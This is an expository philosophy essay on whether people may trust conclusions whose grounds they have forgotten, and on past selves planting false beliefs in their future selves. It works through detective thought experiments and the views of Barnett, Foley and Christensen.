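# Trusting one's past conclusions and the problem of planted illusions

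## What relying on a past conclusion involves

People hold many beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. A woman may be sure that a certain firm is untrustworthy but unable to say why, because she looked into it ten years ago and remembers only her conclusion. Whether she may go on believing it, and on what terms, is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Rational choice theory, which studies how people should act on what they believe and want, is also relevant because her earlier self was an agent who may have had a preference about what she would believe today. With some preparation, people can deceive their future selves, as they can deceive each other.

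The philosopher David James Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, tells a story that contains most of what the subject needs. A detective examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without calling the clues to mind. Years afterwards, when he has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he comes across a long-lost diary and reads in it that it was Plum. Barnett likens the detective at this last stage to the chief, who has somebody's word for it and none of the evidence. (He goes on to argue that ordinary remembering is not like this at all, but that is a theory of memory, and the story is useful without it.)

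The detective who weighed the clues is the *past self*, and the same man later, holding the diary, is the *present self*. "It was Plum" is a *past conclusion*, a belief that he reached by earlier reasoning and now holds, or finds on record, without the reasoning that supported it. A *trace* is whatever now indicates to him what he concluded, such as the ink in the diary, a memory of having solved the case, or a bare conviction that Plum is a murderer, with no memory of any inquiry. In his seventeenth-century *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke described a trace held in memory, where the mind remembers that it was once convinced of a truth but no longer remembers the demonstration.

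A written conclusion usually stays as the writer left it, but a remembered one can change without anyone altering it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* reports that, according to modern psychology, memory selects from what it takes in, expands some of it and mixes in background information, so recalling something is closer to composing it again than to retrieving it from a store. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* finds little evidence that this reconstruction generally makes memory less accurate.

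### Competence and non-interference

When the detective reads "Plum" and believes it, he assumes that he reasoned well at the time (*competence*) and that he did not arrange to mislead himself (*non-interference*). The chief of police makes two very similar assumptions when he relies on testimony. As Barnett observes, everyone knows that testimony is ordinarily only as good as the speaker's beliefs and sincerity. When Barnett turns to memory, he lists the soundness of the earlier judgment and the faithfulness of the record, but not sincerity. That omission is natural for ordinary memory, since people do not dictate their own memories and the usual worry is decay. But sincerity matters for a diary, because someone chose what to write in it.

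Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose the detective is honest but prejudiced against Plum, whom he has never forgiven for failing him in an examination. He reads every ambiguous clue as evidence against Plum, ignores the mud on Green's boots, and writes "It was Plum" because he believes it. The entry accurately records a conclusion that had little to do with the evidence.

The detective lacked a *guard against bias*, meaning a habit, rule or check that stops a reasoner from accepting a conclusion for reasons unconnected with its truth. He could have had a rule of handing over any case in which he knew a suspect, or a habit of writing out the strongest argument against somebody else before settling on a culprit. A *standing guard* is in force throughout the period in question, not only when the reasoner looks back, so a rule the detective adopts at fifty is not a standing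 guard for what he wrote at thirty.

Competence can also fail without deception. Matthew McGrath's *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism* describes a parent who comes to believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because a six-year-old son said so, despite having good reason to doubt the boy's reliability. The belief is false, and the fault lies entirely in how it was formed. The parent later forgets where it came from and keeps it alongside accurate beliefs about Rome and Carthage. Philosophers call such cases *forgotten defeat*. A defeater is a reason to doubt a belief, and here the parent has forgotten the reason but kept the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the parent is now reasonable in keeping it.

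In a variation that is not in Barnett, the detective is competent but dishonest. He weighs the clues carefully and correctly concludes that Green, his brother-in-law, committed the murder. He knows that he is losing his memory, that a court will question him under oath some years from now, and that he is a hopeless liar. So he writes "It was Plum" in his diary, burns his notes, and leaves the diary where he is bound to find it. Later he finds the entry, believes it, and sincerely testifies that Plum did it, as he planned. His belief is false because he lied in the diary, even though he had reasoned correctly about the murder.

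*Interference* is anything the past self did that changes the present self's beliefs or reasoning by means other than evidence or good arguments. A *planted illusion* is a false or unsupported belief, memory or appearance that the past self arranged for the present self to accept as genuine. The diary entry is a planted illusion. Burning the notes was also interference, because it removed the means of correcting a false belief, although it did not plant one. If the detective had instead left himself a fair summary of the clues, he would still have influenced his later beliefs, but this would not have been interference because he would have done it by supplying evidence.

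His guards against bias kept his affection for Green from influencing his conclusion about who killed the victim, but it still influenced what he wrote in his diary.

Both assumptions can also fail together and still leave a true record. Suppose the prejudiced detective wrongly concludes that Plum did it, takes a bribe from Plum, and writes "Green" to mislead his later self. If Green did it, the entry is true. Barnett mentions a similar case from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teacher tells her pupils that humans descended from other hominids without believing it. So a true trace doesn't prove that the past self was competent or honest. A careful, honest detective can also end up with a false trace, because a clever frame-up can fool him, and damp or a stranger's forgery can spoil a record that was sound when he made it.

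In another of Barnett's examples, a person once believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad reasons, and wrote both in a diary with the reasons alongside. Years later, the same person reads only the two conclusions and cannot tell from them which belief had the better reasons. Reading the reasons too would help a good deal against the prejudiced detective, whose dislike of Plum would probably show in his reasoning. It would help much less against the detective who was shielding Green, because someone willing to invent a conclusion can also invent clues to support it.

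### Why the reliance cannot be avoided

A person who believed only what he could justify on the spot would believe very little, because short-term memory is brief and limited. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that an item lasts about 15 to 20 seconds in short-term memory unless the person rehearses it. It also cites George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan's later revision to four, give or take one. A chunk is whatever a person can handle as a single unit. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, whom Barnett quotes, used the older figure of about seven when they pointed out that people rarely hold even a simple argument in mind as a whole and have to step through it a few lines at a time. Cowan's estimate implies that they have to take even fewer lines at a time.

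The detective relies on past conclusions even on the day of the inquiry, long before any diary. The doors were still bolted from the inside, so the killer was in the house. Three people were in the house, and the poison came from a cabinet to which two of them had keys. The reasoning continues like this for a dozen steps. By the time he concludes that Plum did it, he is relying on his conclusion from twenty minutes earlier that the killer was in the house, and he is no longer thinking about the bolts. In any argument too long to hold in mind at once, the reasoner uses earlier steps as results in this way. Tyler Burge's *Content preservation* (1993) takes up the point from Descartes, who had noticed that in a long deduction one only remembers having gone over the earlier links. McGrath describes Burge's concern as the role of memory in arguments that extend over time, where the reasoner accepts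 a premise and later uses it again.

People can stretch their attention by grouping material. The working-memory study *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people who could organise the material into groups recalled sets of up to 12 items, and it cites a man who raised his digit span to about 80 after a year of practice. The study's explanation is that attention itself still holds only a few pointers, each leading to a larger bundle in long-term memory. Grouping therefore still relies on past conclusions. A detective who bundles six observations into "the facts about the doors" can reason further than one who does not, but he has to trust the bundle without continuing to examine what is in it.

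Rechecking the argument has the same limit, since someone who rechecks thirty steps must rely, at the thirtieth, on a memory that the first twenty-nine were in order. Dropping every opinion whose proof one has forgotten would also do great harm beyond any single argument. Locke remarks that if knowledge stored in memory did not count, the person who knew most would know only one truth. Someone who followed this rule could also be argued out of an opinion by anyone who had just read up on the question.

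When the detective relies on a conclusion he reached twenty minutes ago, he can assume non-interference because he has had neither the time nor a motive to plot against himself. Only his competence is in doubt. If he reached the conclusion twenty years ago, he may have had both the time and a motive, so he can't make the same assumption.

### Confidence at one time and across time

So far the detective has either believed that it was Plum or not. Much of the literature works instead with *credences*, which are degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most people in this tradition accept. *Probabilism* requires that if a set of possibilities covers every case without overlap, a person's credences in them must not be negative and must add up to 1. *Conditionalization* requires that when a person learns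 some fact E, and nothing more, they must reduce their credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

Suppose that the detective begins with three suspects and a credence of 0.3 that Plum did it, 0.2 that Green did, and 0.5 that White did. He then learns that White was abroad on the night. White goes to 0. The remaining credences add up to 0.5, so he doubles them, and Plum stands at 0.6 and Green at 0.4. Plum was one and a half times as likely as Green before and still is, as he should be, since White's alibi has no bearing on which of the other two it was. In the notation that Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, uses, with P₀ for the old credences, P₁ for the new ones and H for any hypothesis,

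P₁(H) = P₀(H | E),

where the right-hand side is the old credence in H given E. For Plum this is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Probabilism is a norm for a single time (*synchronic*), while conditionalization is a norm across time (*diachronic*). The detective's credences at one moment are enough to show whether he satisfies probabilism. Suppose he wakes the next morning with a credence of 0.1 in Plum and 0.9 in Green, having learned nothing overnight. His credences still add up to 1, so only a comparison with the day before shows that something has gone wrong. Hedden gives the similar example of a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in a day without new evidence. Nobody would object if different physicists each held one of Frank's views. Most people conclude that a person's beliefs should be consistent with his own earlier opinions in a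 way that they need not be with other people's. Hedden denies this and defends the *time-slice view*, on which what a person should believe now depends only on his present state, and his own past beliefs count for him only as another person's would.

Conditionalization is a rule for taking in evidence, and it doesn't accommodate forgetting. Once a possibility's probability has gone to zero, it stays there whatever the person learns next, because scaling up zero gives zero. By the time the detective opens the diary, he has lost his evidence. If he has forgotten White's alibi entirely and begins to suspect White again, he has made a change that the rule never allows.

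He can, however, treat the entry itself as new evidence. How much it should raise his credence in Plum's guilt depends on how much more likely he was to write "Plum" if Plum did it than if Plum did not, so both assumptions still matter. If his past self was so prejudiced that he would have written "Plum" whatever the clues, or so determined to shield Green that he would have named Plum regardless, the entry is equally likely whether or not Plum did it and should leave his credence unchanged.

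But the present self may suspect neither of these things. He can then obey both rules, update correctly on the entry, and end up nearly certain that an innocent man is a murderer. No error shows in his credences at any one time, or in how they changed when he read the entry. He went wrong years earlier, in what he wrote and what he burned, and rules about credence do not apply to those acts.

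## How a remembered conclusion can justify a present belief

Rules about credence cover how the detective should change his confidence when he learns something, but not whether a conclusion deserves any confidence once its grounds are gone. Philosophers treat that as a question about *justification*. As Barnett uses the word, to call a belief justified is to recommend it as the right thing for someone in that situation to believe, and to call it unjustified is to recommend against it. A justified belief can still be false, as when a competent detective falls for a clever frame-up.

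Many beliefs still seem justified after people have forgotten the good evidence they had for them. The *problem of forgotten evidence* is to explain how such beliefs can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the possibilities: the original justification may survive, something else may replace it, or it may be lost.

Suppose that three detectives are now exactly alike. Each is convinced that Plum committed the murder. None of them remembers any clues, or anything else about how he came to think so, and none has a reason to doubt himself. There is no diary, only the conviction. The *careful* detective examined good clues and reasoned well from them. The *prejudiced* detective disliked Plum and read every clue against him. The *hypnotised* detective never looked at the clues. He wanted to protect his brother-in-law Green, so he paid a hypnotist to leave him convinced that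 it was Plum and to erase the visit from his memory. (Real hypnotists may not be able to do this, but the case only needs somebody who could.)

### Three accounts of the support

On the *preservation account*, the reasons that originally supported a belief go on supporting it after the person has forgotten them. The careful detective's clues justified his belief when he formed it. Because he has kept the belief and learned nothing that counts against it, the clues still justify it, although he can no longer name any of them. Tyler Burge is a leading defender of this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that memory preserves the support for the earlier steps of a long argument, so that the later steps can draw on it.

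The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that philosophers call "preservationism". The first is that a belief which is justified when it enters memory stays justified unless the person acquires a reason to doubt it. The second is that memory can never give a belief justification it did not already have. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, holding that memory preserves justification and sometimes creates it, which matters for the case of the hypnotised detective.

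On the *testimony account*, a memory is a report from the past self, and the present self needs grounds for trusting it. The detective first notices that he seems to remember that it was Plum. From this he can conclude that he once judged it to be Plum, provided he has grounds for thinking that his memory faithfully records his judgments. He can then conclude that it was Plum, provided he also has grounds for thinking that his judgments were generally sound. If he were relying on a diary, he would also need grounds for thinking that the writer was sincere. Barnett, who rejects the account, calls it the diary model and finds versions of it in Descartes, Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock. The grounds need not be evidence, since a defender may hold that people are entitled to trust their memories until something counts against them.

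On the *present-state account*, whether a belief is justified depends only on what the person now has in mind. Its defenders usually hold that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, much as seeming to see a cup is a reason to believe that a cup is there. They disagree about why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Feldman and Earl Conee appeal to what remembering feels like. Berit Brogaard appeals to the fact that an apparent memory can persist despite evidence that it is wrong. Robert Schroer holds that an apparent memory gives the person reason to think that he once justifiably believed the thing. Hedden's time-slice view makes rationality in general, and not just justification, depend only on the person's present state of mind.

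The testimony and present-state accounts are similar because on both, the past matters only through what it has left behind. They differ over what the detective needs before he may trust an apparent memory. On the testimony account he needs some right to think his past self reliable, while on the present-state account he only needs to have no reason to think otherwise. If a testimony theorist grants everyone that right by default, most of the difference disappears.

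### Why a diary is testimony and memory is not

Barnett's argument starts with other people's testimony. Sherlock tells someone that p, and Clouseau tells him that q, an unrelated claim. Sherlock has good reasons for believing p, while Clouseau has only bad reasons for believing q. The hearer's evidence favours neither man, and he believes both. A theory of testimony is *symmetrical* if it implies that the hearer's two beliefs are always equally justified, whatever the other details of the case. It is *asymmetrical* if it allows his belief in p to be justified and his belief in q to be unjustified because of the speakers' different reasons, even though he knows nothing about those reasons.

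Barnett argues against the asymmetrical theories by asking what the hearer ought to do if one of them were right. Bp stands for believing p, Wq for considering q without believing it, and O for what the hearer ought to do.

1. If O(not Bq), then O(Wq). Anyone who considers a claim either believes it or withholds belief from it.
2. O(not both Bp and Wq). Believing Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau would be irrational, because the hearer has no reason to trust one more than the other.
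3. So it cannot be that O(Bp) and O(Wq). If he ought to do each of these things he ought to do both, and line 2 rules that out.
4. So it cannot be that O(Bp) and O(not Bq).

Line 4 denies what an asymmetrical theory implies about the case. An *externalist*, who thinks justification can depend on facts outside the person's perspective, might reply that an irrational combination of beliefs can still be justified. Barnett answers that few externalists go that far. They generally accept that a hearer with strong reasons to distrust a source is not justified in believing it, even if the source is reliable, so they already accept that the hearer's perspective can affect justification.

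The same argument applies to the diary with one well-founded entry and one ill-founded one. Its reader cannot tell which is which, so he cannot reasonably believe only one of them. Even if he is to blame for the ill-founded entry because he wrote it himself, that does not help him tell the entries apart. Barnett concludes that a person's own diary is testimony like anyone else's.

Ordinary memory is different because the reasons aren't forgotten. Suppose that someone comes to believe p on Monday for good reasons and q on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday he recalls both conclusions without thinking of the reasons, though he still remembers them. Barnett accepts that his belief in p is justified and his belief in q is not. Keeping p and dropping q would not be arbitrary, because he can see that his reasons for q are bad. He has also learned nothing since Tuesday, so it would be strange if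 his reasons for either belief had changed just because he wasn't thinking about them.

Barnett explains the difference by the principle that the reasons that justify a belief are the reasons for which the person holds it. When the detective reports to the chief without reviewing the clues, they are still his reason for believing it was Plum. Years later, when he has forgotten everything and reads in his diary that it was Plum, he forms a new belief based on what he has just read.

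A notebook may sometimes count as memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has chronic memory loss and looks everything up in a notebook. They hold that he has a belief about the address of the Museum of Modern Art even before he looks it up. Barnett doubts this, but accepts that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, his reason for the belief is whatever it was when he wrote the address down, and the notebook only preserves it. A false entry that Otto planted there would then be more like a false memory than a lie in a letter.

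Brian Weatherson has challenged the claim that someone who believes q for bad reasons could reasonably give it up. The person would have to reopen the question to discover that his reasons were bad, but he can see no reason to reopen it until he has done so. Weatherson infers that he cannot rationally give up the belief. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, replies that an irrational step can lead to a rational result. A chess player may spend far too long on an unpromising queen sacrifice, see that it forces mate in five moves, and then be entirely rational to play it. This is a good reply, but it works only if the person can still find his bad reasons when he looks for them, which the prejudiced detective could not do however long he looked.

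Barnett limits his case for preservation to people who have forgotten nothing, and leaves forgotten evidence as a harder question. Suppose that by Wednesday the person has forgotten his reasons for both p and q. He is now in much the same position as the diary reader, with two conclusions and no reason to favor either. The argument about Sherlock and Clouseau then seems to apply to his memories too. Barnett makes a strong case that ordinary remembering is not testimony, but extending the preservation account to forgotten reasons requires a further argument.

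### Good reasons forgotten

All three accounts can allow that the careful detective is justified. Their difficulties lie in how they reach that verdict.

On the preservation account, the detective is justified because his clues were good. Matthew Frise asks what happens if the detective later learns something that discredits the evidence he has forgotten. Suppose his case rested on a test for poison, and he now reads that the laboratory was faking its results. If his belief is still justified, it draws on evidence that he has good reason to think worthless. If it is no longer justified, he has lost his justification by reading a story that, as far as he can tell, has nothing to do with Plum. The best reply is probably that he has lost it. On this account his justification always depended on a history he cannot inspect, so he can lose it without noticing.

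Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly raise a milder objection, that a belief should lose some justification when the person forgets very strong evidence for it. A defender can agree and claim only that some of the justification remains.

On the testimony account, the careful detective is justified if he has grounds for trusting his past self. The objection is that he has no way to get them, because most of his evidence that his memory is reliable is itself remembered. Even an argument that began from what he can see in front of him would be too long to follow without memory. In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan tries to avoid this circularity with an argument short enough to grasp in a moment, building on a 1942 suggestion by R. F. Harrod. A man seems to remember that a sound has been going on for a while. If his memory is right, the sound will probably continue, and it does, all within the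 short stretch of time that he experiences as the present. The reliability of his memory is a good explanation of why the sound continued as he expected.

Robert Coburn objected to Harrod that false histories can fit the experience just as well. For example, the sound may have come in ten-minute bursts for the last ten hours, with the latest burst starting thirty seconds ago, so that the man misremembers hearing it for several minutes. That history would also lead him to expect the sound to continue. Hasan argues that his own version of the argument survives this objection. Even if it does, it works best for a sound heard a moment ago. It does very little to show that someone reasoned well about a murder ten years ago, or that he wanted his later self to know the truth. A testimony theorist will probably have to fall back on the default entitlement to show those things.

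On the present-state account, the careful detective is justified because he seems to remember that it was Plum. But most of the time he is not thinking about Plum, and it would be odd if his belief lost its justification whenever he thought about something else. The usual reply is that even then he is disposed to recall that it was Plum, and that this disposition is part of his present state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McGrath and Thomas Senor remain unsatisfied, because it is unclear why a tendency to recall something should be evidence for it.

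### Bad reasons forgotten

In an example from John Greco, which Barnett takes up in his later paper, Maria came to believe last year that Dean Martin is Italian. Her reasons were bad, but she has forgotten them and has no other reason to doubt the belief. The prejudiced detective is in the same position regarding Plum.

On the preservation account, neither of them is justified. The belief had no justification when it entered memory, so there was none to preserve. Alexander Jackson summarizes this as "garbage in, garbage out", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The most serious objection comes from Feldman and McGrath, and Barnett sets it out as an argument with two premises. First, Maria cannot now justifiably give up her belief, since she has no reason to. Second, if she cannot justifiably give it up, she can justifiably keep it, since she has to do one or the other.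 It follows that she can justifiably keep it.

Barnett accepts the first premise and offers a way to resist the second. He suggests that Maria's options are courses of action that began last year. She could form the belief and keep it, form it and later drop it, withhold belief last year and form the belief now, or withhold belief throughout. Plainly she ought to withhold belief throughout, in which case she would have no belief now to keep or drop.

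One objection is that last year is over and Maria has to start from where she is. Barnett answers with an example from Holly Goldman. A driver stuck behind a slow truck in a tunnel is about to change lanes illegally. Given that she is going to change lanes, it would be better if she accelerated, because that would disrupt the traffic less. It does not follow that she ought to accelerate, because she ought to stay in her lane, where accelerating would cause a collision. In the same way, given that Maria has formed the belief, keeping it may be better than dropping it for no reason, but it does not follow that she ought to keep it. As for the length of time involved, Barnett points out that all reasoning takes time. If a person's options can last as long as it takes to think through an argument, there is no obvious limit on how long they can last.

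He calls this last answer tentative, but it shows that a preservation theorist can call Maria's belief unjustified without contradicting himself. It doesn't help Maria much, though, because she cannot tell whether she reasoned badly or well last year.

On the testimony account, the prejudiced detective is as justified as the careful one, since they have the same grounds for trusting their past selves. Feldman, Conee and Jennifer Lackey have defended a similar verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that someone who knows she is generally a careful believer has support for a remembered belief even when she has forgotten a reason to doubt it. Critics will say that this makes a conclusion drawn from spite as justified as one drawn from evidence. A testimony theorist can reply that the two men still differ in what they know. The careful detective may know that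 it was Plum, but the prejudiced detective does not, even if he is right, just as a hearer does not usually gain knowledge from a speaker who had no good reason for what he said. The two would also no longer be equally justified if the prejudiced detective remembered how much he had disliked Plum, because he would then have grounds for distrusting this judgment.

The present-state account also implies that the prejudiced detective is justified. His belief was unjustified when he formed it, so he seems to have improved it just by forgetting where it came from. Senor argues that if people do not lose justification by forgetting their evidence, they should not gain any by forgetting their reasons for doubt. Lackey denies that the two cases have to match.

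A present-state theorist can also reject Senor's starting point. On this account, people who forget their evidence lose their original support, but the apparent memory gives them new support. The same is true of the prejudiced detective. This position is consistent, but it may not remove the feeling that something has gone wrong, because the detective has the apparent memory only as a result of his original mistake.

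### No reasons at all

On the preservation account, the hypnotised detective's belief should be unjustified now, because it was never justified and memory has no justification to preserve. A puzzle of Frise's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes that verdict harder to defend. Ric is an ordinary man with many justified beliefs stored in memory. A demon creates Vic, who has no past but is mentally identical to Ric, with all the same beliefs. Because Vic is in the same state of mind as Ric, some of his beliefs seem to be justified as soon as he exists. If so, their justification was not preserved from an earlier time.

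The puzzle was aimed at *epistemic conservatism*, the theory that having believed something is itself some reason to go on believing it, but it is also a problem for the preservation account. One reply is that memory can create justification as well as preserve it. Vic can then be justified in what he seems to remember, but so can the hypnotised detective. To keep calling the detective unjustified, a preservation theorist must also claim that memory never creates justification, and accept that Vic has none either.

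He can soften this by saying that Vic and the hypnotised detective are blameless but not justified. Barnett considers the same move in the case of Tamron, who believes Al's forecast of rain. She has every reason to think that Al is an expert meteorologist, but he is a crank. Some externalists would say that we should merely excuse her. Barnett thinks that she deserves better than an excuse, because it is rational for her to believe Al. A preservation theorist who agrees about Tamron has to explain why the hypnotised detective is different.

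Barnett's reply about Maria may also apply to the hypnotised detective, because he arranged the hypnosis himself. The reply relied on a better course that Maria could have taken from the start. The detective had one too, since he could have stayed away from the hypnotist and kept an open mind until he had examined the clues. If Green had hypnotised him by force, he would not have had that option and would be in much the same position as Tamron. This defence of the preservation account therefore implies that a belief someone planted in himself can be unjustified even if the same belief would be justified had an enemy planted it. This is surprising, because the detective's present state of mind is the same in both cases.

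On the testimony account, the hypnotised detective has the same grounds for trusting his apparent memories as the other two, and if theirs are good enough, so are his. This holds even though he has no real testimony to trust, since his past self never made the judgment he seems to remember. Similarly, someone who receives a skilful forgery of a friend's letter can be justified in believing what he reads, because he has an apparent letter and a good opinion of his friend.

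On the present-state account, the hypnotised detective is justified because he seems to remember that it was Plum and has no reason to doubt it. McGrath's epistemic conservatism implies nearly the same verdict for a different reason, since from the second moment onwards the detective has an earlier belief to keep. The obvious objection is that this makes justification too easy to get, because anyone who wanted to be justified in believing that Plum was guilty could skip the investigation and be hypnotised instead. A present-state theorist can reply that a man who arranges his own hypnosis is not justified, when he does so, in believing anything about Plum. He knows that he has not looked at the clues and that the conviction he is about to acquire will be worthless as evidence. His later self is justified only because he no longer knows this, and he still does not know who committed the murder.

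### Interference that nobody suspects

Suppose that the hypnotised detective never finds out what he did. On the preservation account, at least if memory cannot create justification, his belief remains unjustified for the rest of his life, even if he is careful in everything else and nobody could have given him a reason for doubt. On the present-state account, his belief stays justified unless he gains some reason to suspect the interference, such as a receipt from the hypnotist.

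On the preservation account, interference destroys justification when it replaces the reasoning behind a belief, as the hypnosis did. If the careful detective burned his notes after reaching his conclusion, his belief would still be justified, because it came from the clues.

The testimony account falls between the other two. On this account, the detective's justification depends on what he has reason to think of his past self in general, so it can weaken even if he doesn't suspect this particular belief. If he remembers once trying to deceive himself about something unrelated, he has weaker grounds for trusting what he seems to remember about Plum.

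The accounts largely agree about cases where there is a definite reason for suspicion. The justification that memory preserves is only provisional, and a strong enough reason for doubt can defeat it even if the doubt is mistaken. Suppose the careful detective buys a second-hand coat and finds in the pocket a hypnotist's receipt for implanting a conviction about Plum, made out to a man with the detective's name. The receipt belonged to the previous owner, and nobody has interfered with the detective's mind. Until he learns this, he should doubt that it was Plum, even though his clues were good and he reasoned well from them.

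## Whether a past self deserves more trust than a stranger

Someone who comes across one of her old opinions usually has no evidence that a hypnotist planted it, and so no particular reason to distrust it. But if she has forgotten her grounds for it, she also has no particular reason to believe it, except that she once held it. Philosophers disagree about whether that fact should count for anything, and whether it should count for more than finding that a stranger held the same opinion. They have mostly argued about honest past selves, and some of their arguments are weaker when the past self had a reason to deceive.

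### Foley's diary problem

Richard Foley (2001), in *Past Opinion and Current Opinion*, imagines finding a diary in his attic that he last wrote in five years ago. It contains a long list of propositions that he believed at the time. He still believes many of them, but some surprise him because he had forgotten ever believing them. The diary contains nothing about why he held these opinions or how he formed them. The *diary problem* is whether the fact that he once believed these things gives him any reason to change his mind now, and if so why. Foley assumes that the entries record what he really believed, so only his past competence is in question.

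Axel Gelfert (2005), reviewing Foley's book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, sets out the three theses that make up Foley's answer. According to the *credibility thesis*, if a person once believed something, that gives him some reason to believe it now. According to the *priority thesis*, he loses that reason if he now holds a conflicting opinion on the same question. According to the *special reason thesis*, even then he may reasonably defer to his past self if he has grounds for thinking that he used to be in a better position to judge. Foley accepts all three theses and applies them to other people's opinions as well as to a person's own past opinions.

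Suppose the detective finds an honest diary entry, "It was Green". If he has no opinion today, the credibility thesis gives him some reason to suspect Green. If he is now convinced it was Plum, the priority thesis allows him to disregard the entry. But if he sees from the date that he wrote it on the evening after he examined the clues, he has a special reason to prefer it to his present conviction.

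### The argument from consistency

Foley's case for the credibility thesis starts from people's trust in their present opinions. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, which contains the diary chapter, he observes that nobody could live a remotely normal life without this trust. He also holds that nobody can prove that his own faculties are reliable without relying on them, so such trust can be reasonable without a proof. A reconstruction of the argument might run as follows.

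1. I trust my present opinions by and large, and it is reasonable for me to do so.
2. My past opinions shaped my present ones in ways I cannot now undo, and I formed them with similar faculties in similar surroundings.
3. If my past opinions were generally unreliable, my present ones probably are too.
4. So I cannot consistently trust my present opinions by and large and give my past opinions no credit at all.
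5. So the fact that I once believed something gives me some reason to believe it, unless something else counts against it.

Line 4 is about past opinions in general, while line 5 is about any one of them. The step between them is weakest for the diary entries that raised the problem, which are the ones Foley no longer believes. Suppose the diary lists 200 propositions and he still believes 180. He needs the argument for the other 20. Because those opinions did not last, they have probably done less to shape what he thinks today. He may simply have forgotten some of them, but he may have given up others for good reasons that he has also forgotten. These 20 therefore deserve less credit than an entry picked at random.

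His past self's good record, 180 propositions right out of 200, is weaker evidence than it seems, because he is marking the list with opinions he largely inherited from that past self. If they share a mistake, he will mark it as correct.

Line 2 also needs care. Gelfert doubts that people in a diverse society have enough in common for Foley to extend the argument to other people, and one person may likewise have too little in common with his distant past self. A man who has left a religious sect may trust his present opinions because they differ from the ones he held as a member. But he probably learned most of his geography and arithmetic in those years, so he can't reject everything he believed then.

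The argument has a more serious problem when the past opinions that shaped the present ones were themselves distorted. The prejudiced detective's dislike of Plum influenced his verdict, which later influenced what he thought of Plum's friends and of the colleagues who defended Plum. If he discovers that he judged Plum out of spite, he should become less confident of everything he built on that judgment. Consistency requires him to treat the old and new opinions alike, which he could do by doubting both. Foley concludes that past opinions deserve trust because he starts by trusting present ones.

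A further difficulty arises when the past self shaped the trace deliberately. The argument supports giving credit to past *opinions*, and such a trace may not record one. The detective who was shielding Green was a good judge of evidence, and he believed Green did it. Any credit he earned as a judge belongs to that opinion and doesn't extend to the entry "It was Plum", which he never believed.

Gelfert argues that even if Foley has shown that other people's opinions deserve some trust, people may lie about what their opinions are. He suggests that people usually have special access to their own opinions, including those they remember having held, and that cases like the rediscovered diary are rare. He then wonders whether this contrast between self and others holds, since people may deceive themselves more often than they like to think.

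The other difficulty is that a planted belief can be a present opinion. Suppose a detective studies the clues, honestly writes "It was Green" in his diary, and then pays a hypnotist to convince him that it was Plum. Years later he finds the diary. He now believes it was Plum, so under the priority thesis that belief outweighs the entry, although the entry records the only genuine conclusion he reached. He can still escape the illusion if the entry's date gives him a special reason to defer to it. If the entry is undated, or if he burned the diary before seeing the hypnotist, following the priority thesis will keep him believing it was Plum.

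### Christensen's case for impartiality

David Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, argues that a person has no reason to favour an opinion just because it is his own. People might think otherwise, he explains, because they keep no separate record of all their evidence, so most of what they have learned survives only in their beliefs. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States, but he cannot remember how he learned it. If he gave up every belief of this kind, he would lose most of what he has learned.

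He thinks he should keep the belief about India because he has reason to suppose he acquired it reliably. He went to school, reads newspapers and has family connections with India, and people do not generally correct his geography. He contrasts this with a case in which his wife is pregnant and he decides, on a whim or from wishful thinking, that the child is a girl. This belief is just as much his own, but he learned nothing in forming it, and his holding it gives him no reason to keep it.

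Someone could accept both verdicts and still say that a person has some reason to keep his own beliefs as long as he has no reason to think them defective. Christensen tests this with an imagined case in which it would be reasonable to replace a belief that has nothing apparently wrong with it. A device called the *belief-downloader* scans two people's brains until it finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree. It then replaces the user's belief with the other person's and switches itself off. The user doesn't know beforehand which belief it will replace.

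At a party, Christensen meets a professional ichthyologist. He should use the device, because she knows more about fish than he does. If he met someone who knew less, he should leave it off. If he met someone exactly as well informed as himself, he thinks using it would make no difference to his chances of getting at the truth. But if the fact that a belief was already his counted even slightly in its favour, he should leave the device off in this last case too.

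An objector might say that one's own beliefs should have an advantage only when one knows nothing about the other person's reliability. Christensen therefore imagines a total stranger and a geographical question on which he has forgotten his evidence. He has no reason to think that he or the stranger is better or worse than average at geography. Again he thinks it does not matter whether he uses the device, because he is as likely to exchange a true belief for a false one as the reverse.

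Christensen concludes with a *Principle of Epistemic Impartiality*: the considerations that determine what it is rational to believe "do not give special status to any of the agent's present opinions" merely because they are the agent's own. People's beliefs are still fairly stable because people usually have only their own opinions to go on. Christensen calls this stability an "artifact of access". Before he learned that an equally expert friend thought mackerel were bigger than pickerel, he could rely only on his own opinion that mackerel were smaller. Once he knew, he should have given the two opinions equal weight.

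Christensen admits that the downloader is not a perfectly clean test. It could make the user inconsistent if it replaced a belief connected to many others, so Christensen restricts it to isolated facts, such as a number of trout species someone has memorized. A problem about memory is harder to remove. If the user remembers that he used to believe there were 17 species, he has some evidence against his new belief that there are 18. If he does not remember, he has lost some knowledge about himself, and he will probably think he has believed there were 18 all along.

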